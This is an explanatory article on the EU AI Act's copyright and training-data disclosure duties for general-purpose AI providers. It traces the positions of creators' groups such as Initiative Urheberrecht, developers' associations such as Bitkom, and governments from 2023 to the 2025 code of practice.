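# Creators and AI developers in dispute over copyright and training-data disclosure in the EU AI Act

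## Copyright, AI training and Parliament's amendment, up to June 2023

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Two of its provisions deal with copyright, and both apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers are the companies and other bodies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. The models can perform many different tasks, and include those behind ChatGPT. A provider must publish a summary of the content used to train its model and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting authors' opt-outs.

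Creators' organisations campaigned for these duties and wanted them stricter. One was Germany's Initiative Urheberrecht (Authors' Rights Initiative), an alliance of more than 40 associations and unions of authors and performers. AI developers and their trade associations called the duties unworkable, burdensome and a threat to trade secrets. The dispute over the wording began in the spring of 2023, but it turns on a 2019 copyright directive and on what happens to a book or a photograph when someone trains a model on it.

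### How training uses works

Much of the material comes from crawling, in which a program visits web pages one after another and saves what it finds. A provider can run its own crawler or use a collection that someone else has made. *Copyright and AI training data* (Buick, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020 and trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl (a stock of web pages that a non-profit of the same name has gathered since 2008), a smaller set of better web text, two datasets of books and the English Wikipedia. Providers also buy licences. *Copyright and Generative AI* (European Copyright Society, 2025) records that news publishers and stock-image companies now sell access to their archives for training, often exclusively.

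Training requires someone to copy the works, however they are obtained. A crawler stores a copy of each page, and the developer may make more copies while cleaning the text and converting it to a uniform format. Some datasets, such as the image collection of the German non-profit LAION, contain only links, so a developer must download the pictures before training on them. The finished model normally holds numerical values that encode patterns in the data rather than copies of the works, although models sometimes reproduce passages nearly word for word. The legal argument about training is therefore mainly about the copies that developers make in the process.

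Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to authorise reproductions. Some scholars would confine that right to uses of a work "as the work", which would exclude copies that only a machine analyses. As the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explains, EU lawmakers instead assumed that text and data mining needed an express exception for legal certainty. EU law has a closed list of exceptions, so a developer without a licence needs one of them to apply.

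### What the 2019 directive permits

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains the relevant exception, which is for text and data mining. The directive defines this as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Courts later had to consider whether this covers the training of generative models.

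Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, on two conditions. The miner must have lawful access to the work, which includes works openly available online, and the rightsholder must not have expressly reserved, "in an appropriate manner", the right to mine it. This reservation, in Article 4(3), is the opt-out. Under the directive's preamble, rightsholders can opt out for online content only by machine-readable means, including metadata and a website's terms and conditions. For other content, they can use a contract or a simple declaration.

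Article 3 is a separate exception for research organisations, such as universities, and for cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums. For scientific research, they may mine anything to which they have lawful access, even if the rightsholder has reserved its rights. Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict Article 3 unenforceable, but it gives commercial miners under Article 4 no such protection. Research organisations may work with private partners, but an organisation does not qualify if a company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results.

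Neither article provides for payment, and the preamble discourages member states from adding any. An author who wants money from a commercial developer therefore has to opt out, so that the developer loses the exception and has to ask for a licence.

### A novelist and her extracts

A novelist who posts a chapter of her latest book on her own website can reserve her rights there in the terms of use, in the page's metadata, or with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated crawlers may visit. If her publisher posts another chapter on its site, she depends on the publisher to reserve the rights there. The reservation on her own site does not stop a university from mining that chapter for research.

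Even on her own site, the novelist cannot be sure that she has reserved her rights properly, because the directive prescribes no format. When a member of the public asked how a machine-readable objection should look, the German justice ministry replied in January 2023 that the technical design was left to practice. The Initiative Urheberrecht (Authors' Rights Initiative) cited this answer in its position paper of 19 April 2023, *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI*. It also complained that many crawlers ignore reservations, and that a company can get the same material from a research organisation that no reservation binds. The second complaint is slightly overstated. Article 3 covers copying for scientific research, and a company that trains a commercial product on a research body's collection may well need Article 4 for its own copying. But to argue this, the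 novelist would have to know that the company had used the collection.

If a developer ignores a writer's reservation of rights, she may struggle to prove it. Her server logs may show that a crawler visited, but not what happened to the page afterwards, and they don't cover the copy on her publisher's site. The model itself consists of numbers, so she can't simply search it for her text. A chatbot's ability to summarise her plot isn't proof either, because the information may have come from reviews. Article 4 of the directive makes proof harder still, because it requires developers to delete their copies, and with them the evidence, once the mining no longer needs them.

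Visual artists were in a better position for a while, at least with one model. LAION's dataset was public, and a website, Have I Been Trained, let artists remove their pictures from the training set for the next version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By late April 2023, according to the company behind the site, users had removed more than a billion works. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, described the tool in a Kluwer Copyright Blog post of 9 May 2023, *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, and concluded that the opt-out depends heavily on the public availability of training datasets.

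Developers, meanwhile, were disclosing less about their training data. OpenAI had listed the main sources for GPT-3, but in March 2023 it said only that GPT-4 was trained on a mix of publicly available data and data licensed from third parties, citing competition and safety as its reasons for withholding more. Buick sees some merit in these reasons but finds them largely unconvincing, since a company that wants to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands would do better to guard the model itself than a description of its data. Many observers suspected that the real motive was fear of copyright claims.

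### The case for disclosure and its limits

The argument for making developers publish what they used is that rightsholders cannot otherwise enforce their legal power to refuse. A rightsholder who cannot tell whether her refusal has been respected cannot sue over a breach, and a developer who knows this has little reason to pay for a licence. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (Matulionyte, 2026) argues that rightsholders in general must first prove that a developer used their content at all, and that even those who would rather negotiate than litigate need to know whether and how it was used.

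People who disagreed on most other points supported training-data transparency. Communia, an association that defends the public domain, considered the opt-out a fair balance between creators and developers, but in 2023 it also wanted a robust transparency rule so that creators could make an informed choice about opting out. Transparency also has uses outside copyright, since outsiders who can examine training data may find biases that the developer missed.

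Buick argues that creators hoped for too much from disclosure, which helps people enforce existing law and is therefore only as useful as the rights they already have. In the United States, where the question is whether training counts as "fair use", an author may learn that a company used her book and still have no power to object. In the EU she can opt out, but Buick considers this a weak right. A novelist who found her chapter on a complete list of the training data would still have to show that she had reserved her rights in a valid form, and there is no agreed form.

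Payment is harder still, because a large model may draw on millions of works, and even a small cost of negotiating over each would make individual licences unworkable. In music, collecting societies avoid this problem by licensing whole repertoires at once. But no existing repertoire comes near the volume that a large model needs, and Buick doubts that a large enough society could arise without government backing. Buick expects developers to sign deals with publishers and other large copyright owners, who will then press authors to waive their opt-outs in standard contracts, and little of the money would reach the authors.

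Buick's last point is a forecast, and collective licensing could turn out better than he expects. The core of the objection is difficult to answer, though, and the creators' own campaign had conceded much of it two years earlier. The Authors' Rights Initiative wrote in its April 2023 paper that transparency alone would "not solve the issue of illegitimate value extraction". It wanted providers to show how they had collected their data and checked for reservations. They would also have to show that they had used no reserved works, had obtained none through third parties such as research organisations, and had compensated everyone whose protected works they had used without consent. A provider that could not show a legal ground for using protected material would have to stay off the market until the rightsholders agreed. Buick does call transparency necessary, and the novelist's case supports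 this, because a stronger right would be just as hard to enforce if nobody knew what had gone into the model.

### How copyright entered the AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. The proposal then went to the two bodies that amend and adopt EU laws, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Neither the proposal nor the Council's position, settled in December 2022, contained a copyright duty. The law firm Freshfields, in *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), found the omission from the 2021 draft unsurprising because the mining exception was then so new.

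OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its position on the AI Act. The Act could still be amended, whereas the Commission had said it was not planning to revise the copyright directive, a change the Initiative Urheberrecht wanted as a second step. On 19 April 2023, German creators' associations sent their demands to the EU institutions. Reuters' *German authors, performers call for tougher ChatGPT rules amid copyright concerns* (2023) reports that there were 42 associations, representing more than 140,000 authors and performers. The first item on their list of minimum requirements was "full transparency about the training material used".

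Within days, Parliament's negotiators agreed on a text. *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter, 2023) reported on 28 April that the disclosure rule had been added late, in the previous two weeks. According to its source, some members had first proposed banning the use of copyrighted material for training altogether, but gave this up in favour of transparency. The Authors' Rights Initiative welcomed the agreement to put specific obligations on generative AI. Two committees approved the draft on 11 May, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

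The European Parliament's text added Article 28b(4)(c), which applied to providers of "foundation models" (called general-purpose AI models in the final Act) used to generate text, images, audio or video. These providers had to document and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of "training data protected under copyright law". The rule applied "without prejudice" to copyright legislation, so it left the 2019 exception unchanged. It gave authors information but no new right to refuse the use of their work or to be paid for it, and it did not require providers to have a copyright policy. Breaches carried fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

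### Why critics called it impossible

The last four words, "protected under copyright law", were the problem, because a provider cannot summarise the protected part of a dataset without knowing which part that is. Quintais had already criticised an earlier, leaked draft, which asked for "a summary" but not a "sufficiently detailed" one, and called the duty "impossible to comply with". His reasons apply equally to the text that Parliament passed. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, and the threshold of originality is low, so almost any paragraph or snapshot may qualify. Protection and ownership differ from country to country, and the available data on ownership is poor.

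It can be hard to tell which material in a training set is protected by copyright. On a saved page from a cooking forum, for example, the bare list of ingredients is probably free for anyone to use, but the anecdote above it probably belongs to whoever wrote it, under a pseudonym, in a country the page does not mention. The photograph may come from a magazine. A lawyer could spend an afternoon on this page and still not be certain, and a training set contains millions of items. Freshfields noted that the EU has no copyright register to consult, so determining whether a work is protected requires legal analysis and sometimes litigation. The firm expected providers to list both too much and too little, and asked how the disclosure duty would fit with their legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets.

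Slaughter and May's *Transparency and generative AI*, another law firm's comment on the committees' text, argued that developers could hardly disclose granular details of millions of data points, but that a very general summary might not provide the transparency it was meant to. A summary that listed only "books and web pages", for example, would not tell a novelist whether their work had been used.

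Quintais argued that it was impossible to provide an itemised list of all or most protected works with their owners. Parliament had asked only for a summary, though it did not explain how detailed was "sufficiently detailed". Quintais blamed haste, since nobody had assessed what the rule would mean in practice. He proposed giving rightsholders access to the datasets so that they could exercise their opt-outs, or changing the duty to one of best efforts. A simpler solution was for providers to name the sites they crawled and the datasets they took, which they can do without deciding who owns the contents. The final Act requires a summary of the "content used for training" and no longer asks providers to separate protected works from the rest.

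## The negotiations over the AI Act, June 2023 to May 2024

After its vote in June 2023, Parliament took its disclosure rule into the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on the final text of an EU law. Neither the Council nor the Commission had proposed anything on copyright. Creators' organisations therefore had to defend the rule while asking for a stricter one, and developers' associations had about six months to get it removed.

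### What the creators wanted

The Initiative Urheberrecht, whose members include associations of journalists, photographers, musicians, actors and novelists, published its position on generative AI in September 2023. Its spokesperson, the composer Matthias Hornschuh, said in the *Current IU Position Paper on generative AI* (2023) that one could argue at length about whether fear of AI was justified, but that AI "certainly justifies anger". The full German paper, *Generative KI* (2023), demanded a comprehensive transparency duty that would let authors and performers find out whether a developer had trained on their works, to what extent, and how far the model's output drew on them.

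A novelist could find out whether a developer had used her book only from a list of titles or a way to search the data, which Parliament's "sufficiently detailed summary" would not have required. On 21 November, in a paper published by SPIO (2023), the film industry's umbrella association, German rightsholders asked for records that allowed the exact identification of all protected content used in training.

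The Initiative Urheberrecht argued that without such records, creators often have to infer from a model's output whether their work was used. If a request for a picture in a certain artist's style produces a very close match, the developer probably trained on that artist's work. This inference is uncertain, since a model might also have learned a well-known style from imitators, but that is a reason to want better evidence. The alliance also reported, citing leading computer scientists, that developers usually keep their datasets after training, partly so that they can repeat a run and compare the results. If so, developers would still have the information that creators were asking for.

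The alliance went further and denied that the text and data mining exception covers the training of generative AI at all. It argued that mining means studying data to learn something from it. Training also analyses data, it said, but the extracted features stay inside the model, where no human can read them, and the purpose is to generate new content. The paper cited Axel Voss, the member of Parliament who had steered the 2019 directive, as saying that its drafters had not thought of AI. The paper added that developers had collected much of their data before the exception existed. The alliance acknowledged that others read the law differently, and wanted the exception to carry a duty to pay if they were right.

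The German government was among those who read it differently. In *Auswirkungen von Künstlicher Intelligenz auf das Urheberrecht im Kulturbereich* (2023), a written answer to parliament of 1 December, the government took the view that the exception covers AI training in principle. It pointed out that the directive lists patterns, trends and correlations only as examples of what a miner may extract, and that the preamble mentions the development of new technologies. The government has the better argument on the wording. The definition begins with "any automated analytical technique", which matters more than what Voss and his colleagues had in mind.

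Other creators' groups focused on disclosure. VAUNET (2023), which represents private broadcasters in Germany, said that Parliament's rule went in the right direction but needed to be more precise. On 23 November, about fifteen European organisations of journalists, literary translators, scriptwriters and songwriters called for a duty to prove that training was lawful. They warned that existing protections would not have "the slightest chance to work" without strong record-keeping and transparency (Mangin, *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*).

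### Bitkom's objections

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, has more than 2,200 members, including over 500 start-ups and almost all the global players. Its *Position on the AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright* (November 2023) set out the developers' case and called for the disclosure rule to be deleted.

Bitkom thought that copyright rules, if anyone needed them, belonged in a different law, because the AI Act deals with product safety and market entry. It also objected that nobody had carried out an impact assessment. Six technology associations made both points in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement of 27 November. Creators replied to the first point that the copyright directive could not protect them without disclosure, and that the EU was not due to evaluate that directive until 2026. The second objection was accurate, and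 Quintais had blamed the same haste in May, but it applied equally to the copyright duty that Bitkom went on to propose.

Bitkom had a stronger argument when it repeated what lawyers had said since the spring, that no provider can check the copyright status of every item. Creators did not have to refute this, because they could look for their works just as well in a list of everything a provider had used. The Spanish government, which was negotiating for the Council, had already proposed wording that covered all training content. Bitkom quoted this proposal in its paper but wrote its own amendment to Parliament's older text.

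It also argued that the opt-out already gave rightsholders enough control, since robots.txt is widely used and fairly easy to set up. The Initiative Urheberrecht replied that the law should not insist on machine-readable opt-outs until there were standards for them and creators could penalise breaches. The German government accepted the mining exception but did not think the opt-out was enough on its own. It supported transparency rules so that rightsholders could find out whether developers had used their works and respected their opt-outs.

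Bitkom's remaining objections were that disclosure would expose trade secrets and that the amount of detail would deter start-ups and their investors. It gave no example of such a secret and no estimate of the cost. These objections are more serious the more detail the rule requires. A list of every page in a dataset, with the filters applied, could help a competitor rebuild a dataset that was expensive to create. A statement that a model was trained on Common Crawl, Wikipedia and a licensed news archive would reveal much less, and even a small company could write it. Communia's *AI Act* (2024) compared the summary to the ingredients list on a Coca-Cola bottle, which has never given away the recipe. The comparison slightly understates the risk, because the choice of data can itself be a competitive advantage, but it shows that a company can disclose some information about its training data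 and keep the rest secret.

Instead of the summary, Bitkom proposed "a clear and easily comprehensible report" for each model on its compliance with the mining exception, including opt-outs. The report would not have had to disclose trade secrets or other confidential information, so rightsholders would have had to take the provider's word for its compliance. A photographer, for example, could have learned from it that the provider's crawler obeyed robots.txt, but not that the provider had also bought a dataset containing her pictures.

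### From Parliament's wording to Article 53

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of that name, and Communia took a position between the two camps. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), published on 23 October, defended the mining exception, as Bitkom did, but supported more transparency about all training data, copyrighted or not. The signatories did not want developers to have to list every item. They considered this impractical and unnecessary for checking compliance, though an author who wants to know about one book has reason to doubt that it is unnecessary. The signatories also asked for lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source projects, since only a few large corporations could afford to comply with heavy ones.

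Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023. Its proposal for the trilogue of 24 October, which Bitkom quotes, already contained much of the eventual compromise. The final wording is in *Article 53* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

| Text | Compliance with copyright law | Disclosure of training content |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | No copyright policy required | Public summary of the use of "training data protected under copyright law" |
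| Spanish Presidency, October 2023 | Providers should demonstrate "adequate measures" to train lawfully and respect opt-outs | Public summary of "the content used for training", plus information on copyright policies; template from the AI Office |
| Final Act, Article 53(1)(c) and (d) | Providers must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and to identify and comply with opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technologies | Public summary of "the content used for training", on a template from the AI Office |

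The Spanish and final wording covers all training content, so providers no longer have to sort protected works from the rest. Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI Act compromise*, a December 2023 blog post, called this a clear improvement. The duty also became wider. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) points out that it is now a general transparency rule, not limited to copyright-protected data.

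Creators did less well on the other duty. The Spanish proposal would have made providers show that they had taken adequate measures to train lawfully, which came close to the proof of legality that the Initiative Urheberrecht had demanded in April. It would also have made them publish information about their copyright policies, which Creative Commons and Communia had welcomed. Article 53(1)(c) obliges a provider to have a policy but not to publish it. The final text is, however, a little firmer than the draft of early December. It replaces "respect" with "comply with" and adds related rights, such as those of performers and record companies.

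The copyright policy also weakened the creators' position on the mining exception. Article 53(1)(c) refers expressly to the opt-out in the 2019 directive, and an opt-out from mining only matters for training if training counts as mining. Wolters Kluwer thought that this should end the discussion, whatever lawmakers had intended in 2019. Some scholars still maintain that generative training falls outside the exception, but anyone who argues this now has to explain why lawmakers told AI developers to respect an opt-out from an exception that did not apply to them.

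Both copyright duties also apply to providers of open-source models. Article 53(2) exempts these providers only from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, and the exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. For a model to qualify as open source, its provider must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use, but not its training data. According to Recital 104, in the Act's preamble, the copyright duties still apply because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data went into the model or how the provider complied with copyright law.

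### France, Germany and the trade-secret clause

In November 2023 it was uncertain whether the Act would contain binding duties for these models. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news site Euractiv that France, Germany and Italy wanted to limit the rules for powerful models to codes of conduct, to avoid holding back start-ups such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both companies had lobbied their governments, according to sources quoted by Foo of Reuters. An alliance of 15 authors' and translators' organisations from the German-speaking countries protested in Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture friendly AI regulation* that self-regulation would bring no sanctions for copyright violations.

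Parliament insisted on binding rules. After more than 37 hours of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that imposed transparency duties on providers of all general-purpose models and further duties on those whose models pose a systemic risk. The head of the German music collecting society GEMA called the deal a step in the right direction but still wanted providers to submit detailed evidence of the content they had used. The member states' ambassadors still had to approve the deal, and in January it looked as if France and Germany might not back it.

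The German government opposed binding rules but took a milder position on copyright. In its answer to parliament of 25 October, *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, it welcomed training-data transparency in principle, provided that the rules were reasonable for providers and technically feasible, and took account of security and legitimate confidentiality. It shared some of Bitkom's concerns but did not adopt its demand to drop the summary.

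The creators were still worried, and on 26 January 2024 the 44 associations of the alliance, together with press, publishing, film and music associations and collecting societies, wrote to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and four members of his government. In Initiative Urheberrecht's *Open letter to the Federal Government* (2024), they asked Germany to approve the text without further restrictions at the creators' expense. They called the compromise "the absolute minimum level of protection" and denied that it overregulated technology companies. The compromise fell well short of their September demands, but by then they had more to lose than to gain from reopening the negotiations. Four days later the digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would support the deal. Bertuzzi attributes this to Wissing's isolation within the governing coalition, so the letter may not have made much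 difference.

According to *Le Monde*, as reported by Communia, the French government thought that the summary would violate developers' business secrets. It proposed replacing the public document with a third party that would collect rightsholders' requests and pass them on to the companies. Communia objected that this would turn public transparency into a privilege for rightsholders, and that it could not work because everyone who publishes online is a rightsholder. Both criticisms are reasonable, but a third party that could make companies answer might have told the novelist whether her book was in the data, which a public summary was unlikely to do. Bertuzzi reports that the French government was divided, with the culture ministry opposing the economy ministry's position out of concern for rightsholders.

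By then the negotiators had settled the Act's articles, so France could seek changes only to the preamble. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that Paris secured a mention of business secrecy in a recital, a numbered paragraph of the preamble that explains the law. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) is more critical, saying that France had "backed down" on a provision it considered too broad.

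The wording of Recital 107 suggests that France gained a little. The December draft called for a summary "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example a list of the main data collections and a narrative account of other sources. The final recital calls for a "generally comprehensive" summary and requires "due account" of trade secrets and confidential business information. It also says the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to exercise and enforce their rights.

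This gives providers an argument for leaving detail out of the summary, but no right to withhold it. Article 53(1)(b), which requires providers to inform companies that build on their models, expressly protects trade secrets. Point (d), which requires them to publish the summary, does not, although Bitkom had asked for such a protection. The dispute then moved to what counts as a secret. In December 2024, Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) argued in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, written for an advisory council to the French culture ministry, that the recital protects methods such as filtering but allows the publication of a precise list of content. Communia had drawn the same distinction, between recipe and ingredients, when it opposed the French government ten months earlier.

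The ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February 2024. Parliament adopted it on 13 March, and the ministers did so unanimously on 21 May, as Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) records.

### Training abroad and the limits of supervision

A provider can copy works and train a model entirely outside the EU, then place the model on the EU market. Under Recital 106, any provider that places a model on that market should meet the Act's copyright-policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which it copies the works, so that no provider gains an advantage by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

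The main legal dispute the negotiators left unresolved is whether the recital has this effect. In January 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) defended the rule as an ordinary condition of doing business in a market, at least if it covers only data that originates in the EU. The firm expected the Act's documentation duties to expose companies that trained models abroad to get around the rules. Other supporters rely on Article 2, which applies the Act to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

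Quintais (2025) makes the opposing case in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, a paper for the Lisbon Council. The think tank received support for the project from Meta and Google, though Quintais states that he worked with academic independence. Copyright is territorial, so whether copying is lawful depends on the law of the country where it happens. Quintais uses an example from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert: a company trains a model in Japan, where the rules on mining differ from the EU's, and then offers it in Europe. Japanese law governs the copying, so the company has probably not infringed copyright, even if it ignored every European opt-out. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not apply to copying in Japan. A recital is not binding and cannot extend that law's scope.

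Some scholars have suggested a compromise in which the duty would apply when a provider scrapes websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais doubts this would work, because many sites keep copies on servers around the world, and it may be impossible to tell which server a crawler used.

Quintais is right that a recital cannot create a duty, but supporters can argue that the recital only explains a duty already in the article. Product safety laws routinely set conditions for goods made elsewhere, and Article 53(1)(c) can likewise be read as a rule about how a provider must train to sell in Europe. On Quintais's reading, a provider that trained only in Japan could meet the duty with a policy that ignored European opt-outs, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the provision. His reading does fit better with how copyright normally works, and it shows that Bitkom had a point about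 mixing copyright with product regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still listed the question as unsettled in October 2026. Even if the supporters are right, a provider that broke the rule would face a fine under the AI Act, but its copying abroad would not infringe EU copyright.

The preamble also limits what the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has to check. Under *Recital 108*, it should monitor whether providers have met the two duties, but without a "work-by-work assessment" of their training data. It can check that a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary, but it is not expected to find out whether the data included a particular novel or whether the provider ignored the author's opt-out. The Act leaves copyright enforcement as it was, so the author would have to take those questions to court, using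 whatever she had learned from the summary.

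## The code of practice and the disclosure template, 2024 to July 2025

The AI Act does not define what a copyright policy must contain, or how much detail makes a summary "sufficiently detailed". Lawmakers left the first question to a code of practice and the second to a template, and the AI Office was to organise both after the Act came into force in August 2024. One advantage of a code is that the AI Office can arrange a new version as the technology changes, whereas amending the Act could take years. Creators and developers therefore had the same argument again, this time about crawlers, file formats and percentages.

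### A voluntary code and a mandatory template

According to European Commission guidance, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must use the template for its public summary. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires all providers to have an adequate copyright policy. Signatories can point to the code to show that they have one, while other providers must show it in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

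Neither document changes copyright law. The preamble to the code's copyright chapter states that following the code does not amount to complying with EU copyright law, so an author can still sue a signatory.

The difference in legal weight also affected the drafting. Communia's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the code could contain only commitments that providers were willing to sign. The Commission did not need developers' consent for the template, so creators had more reason to hope it would be strict.

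### What the copyright chapter requires

Independent experts wrote the code, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented on the drafts. Alexander Peukert, the legal scholar who devised the example of the model trained in Japan, led the copyright work with Céline Castets-Renard. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final code did not appear until 10 July. Its copyright chapter has five measures.

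The first is the policy itself. A signatory must set it out in a single document, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it. The code encourages but does not require signatories to publish a summary.

The second measure covers lawful access. Signatories' crawlers may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and must skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The code does not require them to skip pirate sites that no court or authority has yet recognised as such, although copying from those sites could still infringe copyright. In March, the Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen warned of this gap in its comment *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, arguing that court cases take so long that developers could essentially obtain all books, films and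 music from the remaining sites.

The third measure, on opt-outs, requires signatories' crawlers to read and follow robots.txt. They must also comply with other machine-readable protocols, such as metadata attached to a file, but only if the protocol either has been adopted by a European or international standards body or is technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level talks that include AI providers. The Commission later consulted on which protocols qualify.

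The tests matter because robots.txt does not suit many authors. Communia's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) explains that the file cannot tell every crawler at once not to use a work for AI training, that only whoever runs the website can edit it, and that it does little for music and films that circulate mainly outside the open web. The novelist could ask for an opt-out in the metadata of the chapter on her publisher's site, but the code obliges signatories to respect it only if the format has passed one of the tests. The code does not change her rights under the 2019 directive, so a signatory whose crawler ignored her metadata might comply with the code and still infringe her copyright.

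Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and offer rightsholders automatic notice when that information changes. The code encourages signatories that run a search engine to ensure that opting out of training does not harm a site's search indexing.

The fourth measure requires signatories to take proportionate technical precautions against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. Providers of open-source models can instead warn users in the documentation, since a ban could conflict with an open licence.

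The fifth measure requires signatories to provide a contact point and a complaints procedure. They must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. Complaints must concern a breach of the code, so the novelist can complain that a crawler ignored her robots.txt file, but not merely that a company trained on her book.

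### How the commitments changed

The experts published drafts of the code on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm Bristows, summarises the measures in the November draft. The table traces three commitments from that draft to the final text.

| Commitment | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
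| Datasets from third parties | Reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract | Seek assurances about private datasets and test whether they are plausible; otherwise examine samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the collector's crawler followed robots.txt | No separate commitment |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts | Best efforts, in proportion to the provider's size | Best efforts, for standardised or generally agreed protocols | Must comply, for standardised or generally agreed protocols |
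| Subject of complaints | Use of works to develop a model | Unauthorised use of specific works | Breaches of the code | Breaches of the code, with a duty to act on complaints |

The rule on third-party datasets mattered because a provider can avoid every crawling rule by taking data that someone else has crawled. The Initiative Urheberrecht had complained about this in April 2023. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Nuria Oliver, Peukert and their colleagues presented in December, would have required signatories to examine random samples of a public dataset to judge whether its makers had respected copyright. Three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) required only reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler had followed robots.txt, for example by looking at the third party's website.

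A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders responded on 28 March in a statement released by the publishers' association STM, *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act's GPAI*. The coalition warned that the weaker rule could guide providers towards infringement, and concluded that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." Technology companies objected that the same draft was too demanding. CCIA Europe, one of their lobby groups, told Euronews (2025) that the draft's "far-ranging obligations regarding copyright and transparency" would threaten trade secrets. The final code, from July, drops the dataset measure and leaves only a reminder that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped, which is a better result for developers on this point than any of the drafts offered.

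Creators had more success with opt-outs. Rightsholders and civil society groups had criticised the emphasis on robots.txt since November. According to Communia's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair answered that robots.txt was the only technical solution in large-scale use, so the code could not fully commit signatories to any other. Communia wanted the same commitment for every standardised protocol. The July text drops the phrase "best efforts" and comes close to this, although AI providers take part in the talks that decide whether a protocol without a formal standard counts as generally agreed.

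The March text narrowed the complaints procedure, and the coalition called what remained "an empty gesture". The July text partly answered this criticism by obliging signatories to act on complaints, but it did not restore complaints about individual works.

The December draft asked for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access, wording that both camps disliked. Rightsholders objected that the 2019 directive makes lawful access a condition of the mining exception, so trying to meet it is not enough. Others, including Communia, feared that miners would have to make checks the directive does not require. In March the experts replaced the clause with the ban on circumventing technical barriers and a promise of reasonable efforts to exclude pirate sites. The final text made that promise a firm obligation, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General Purpose AI Code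 of Practice* notes.

The experts also narrowed the rule on outputs. In November they encouraged providers to have their customers promise to take measures against repeated outputs "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. Model providers and civil society groups replied that the Act's copyright duty does not cover those customers, and Communia added that a similar output can be lawful, such as a parody. The experts dropped the promise in December and the similarity test in March.

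In December they had also asked signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but in March they made this optional, and it remained so. Communia took the change as a sign that AI companies did not want the transparency. Creators did regain something in the final code, which restored the firm duty to publish crawler information that the March draft had softened.

### Who signed

Euronews reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) later listed 21 signatories.

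OpenAI regarded the code as a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Google signed but warned that "departures from EU copyright law" and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe, in a statement quoted in Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*. Google did not identify the departures in that passage. The robots.txt commitment is hardly a departure, since the directive already requires commercial data miners to respect valid opt-outs, but the measure on outputs goes beyond the opt-outs that Article 53(1)(c) singles out.

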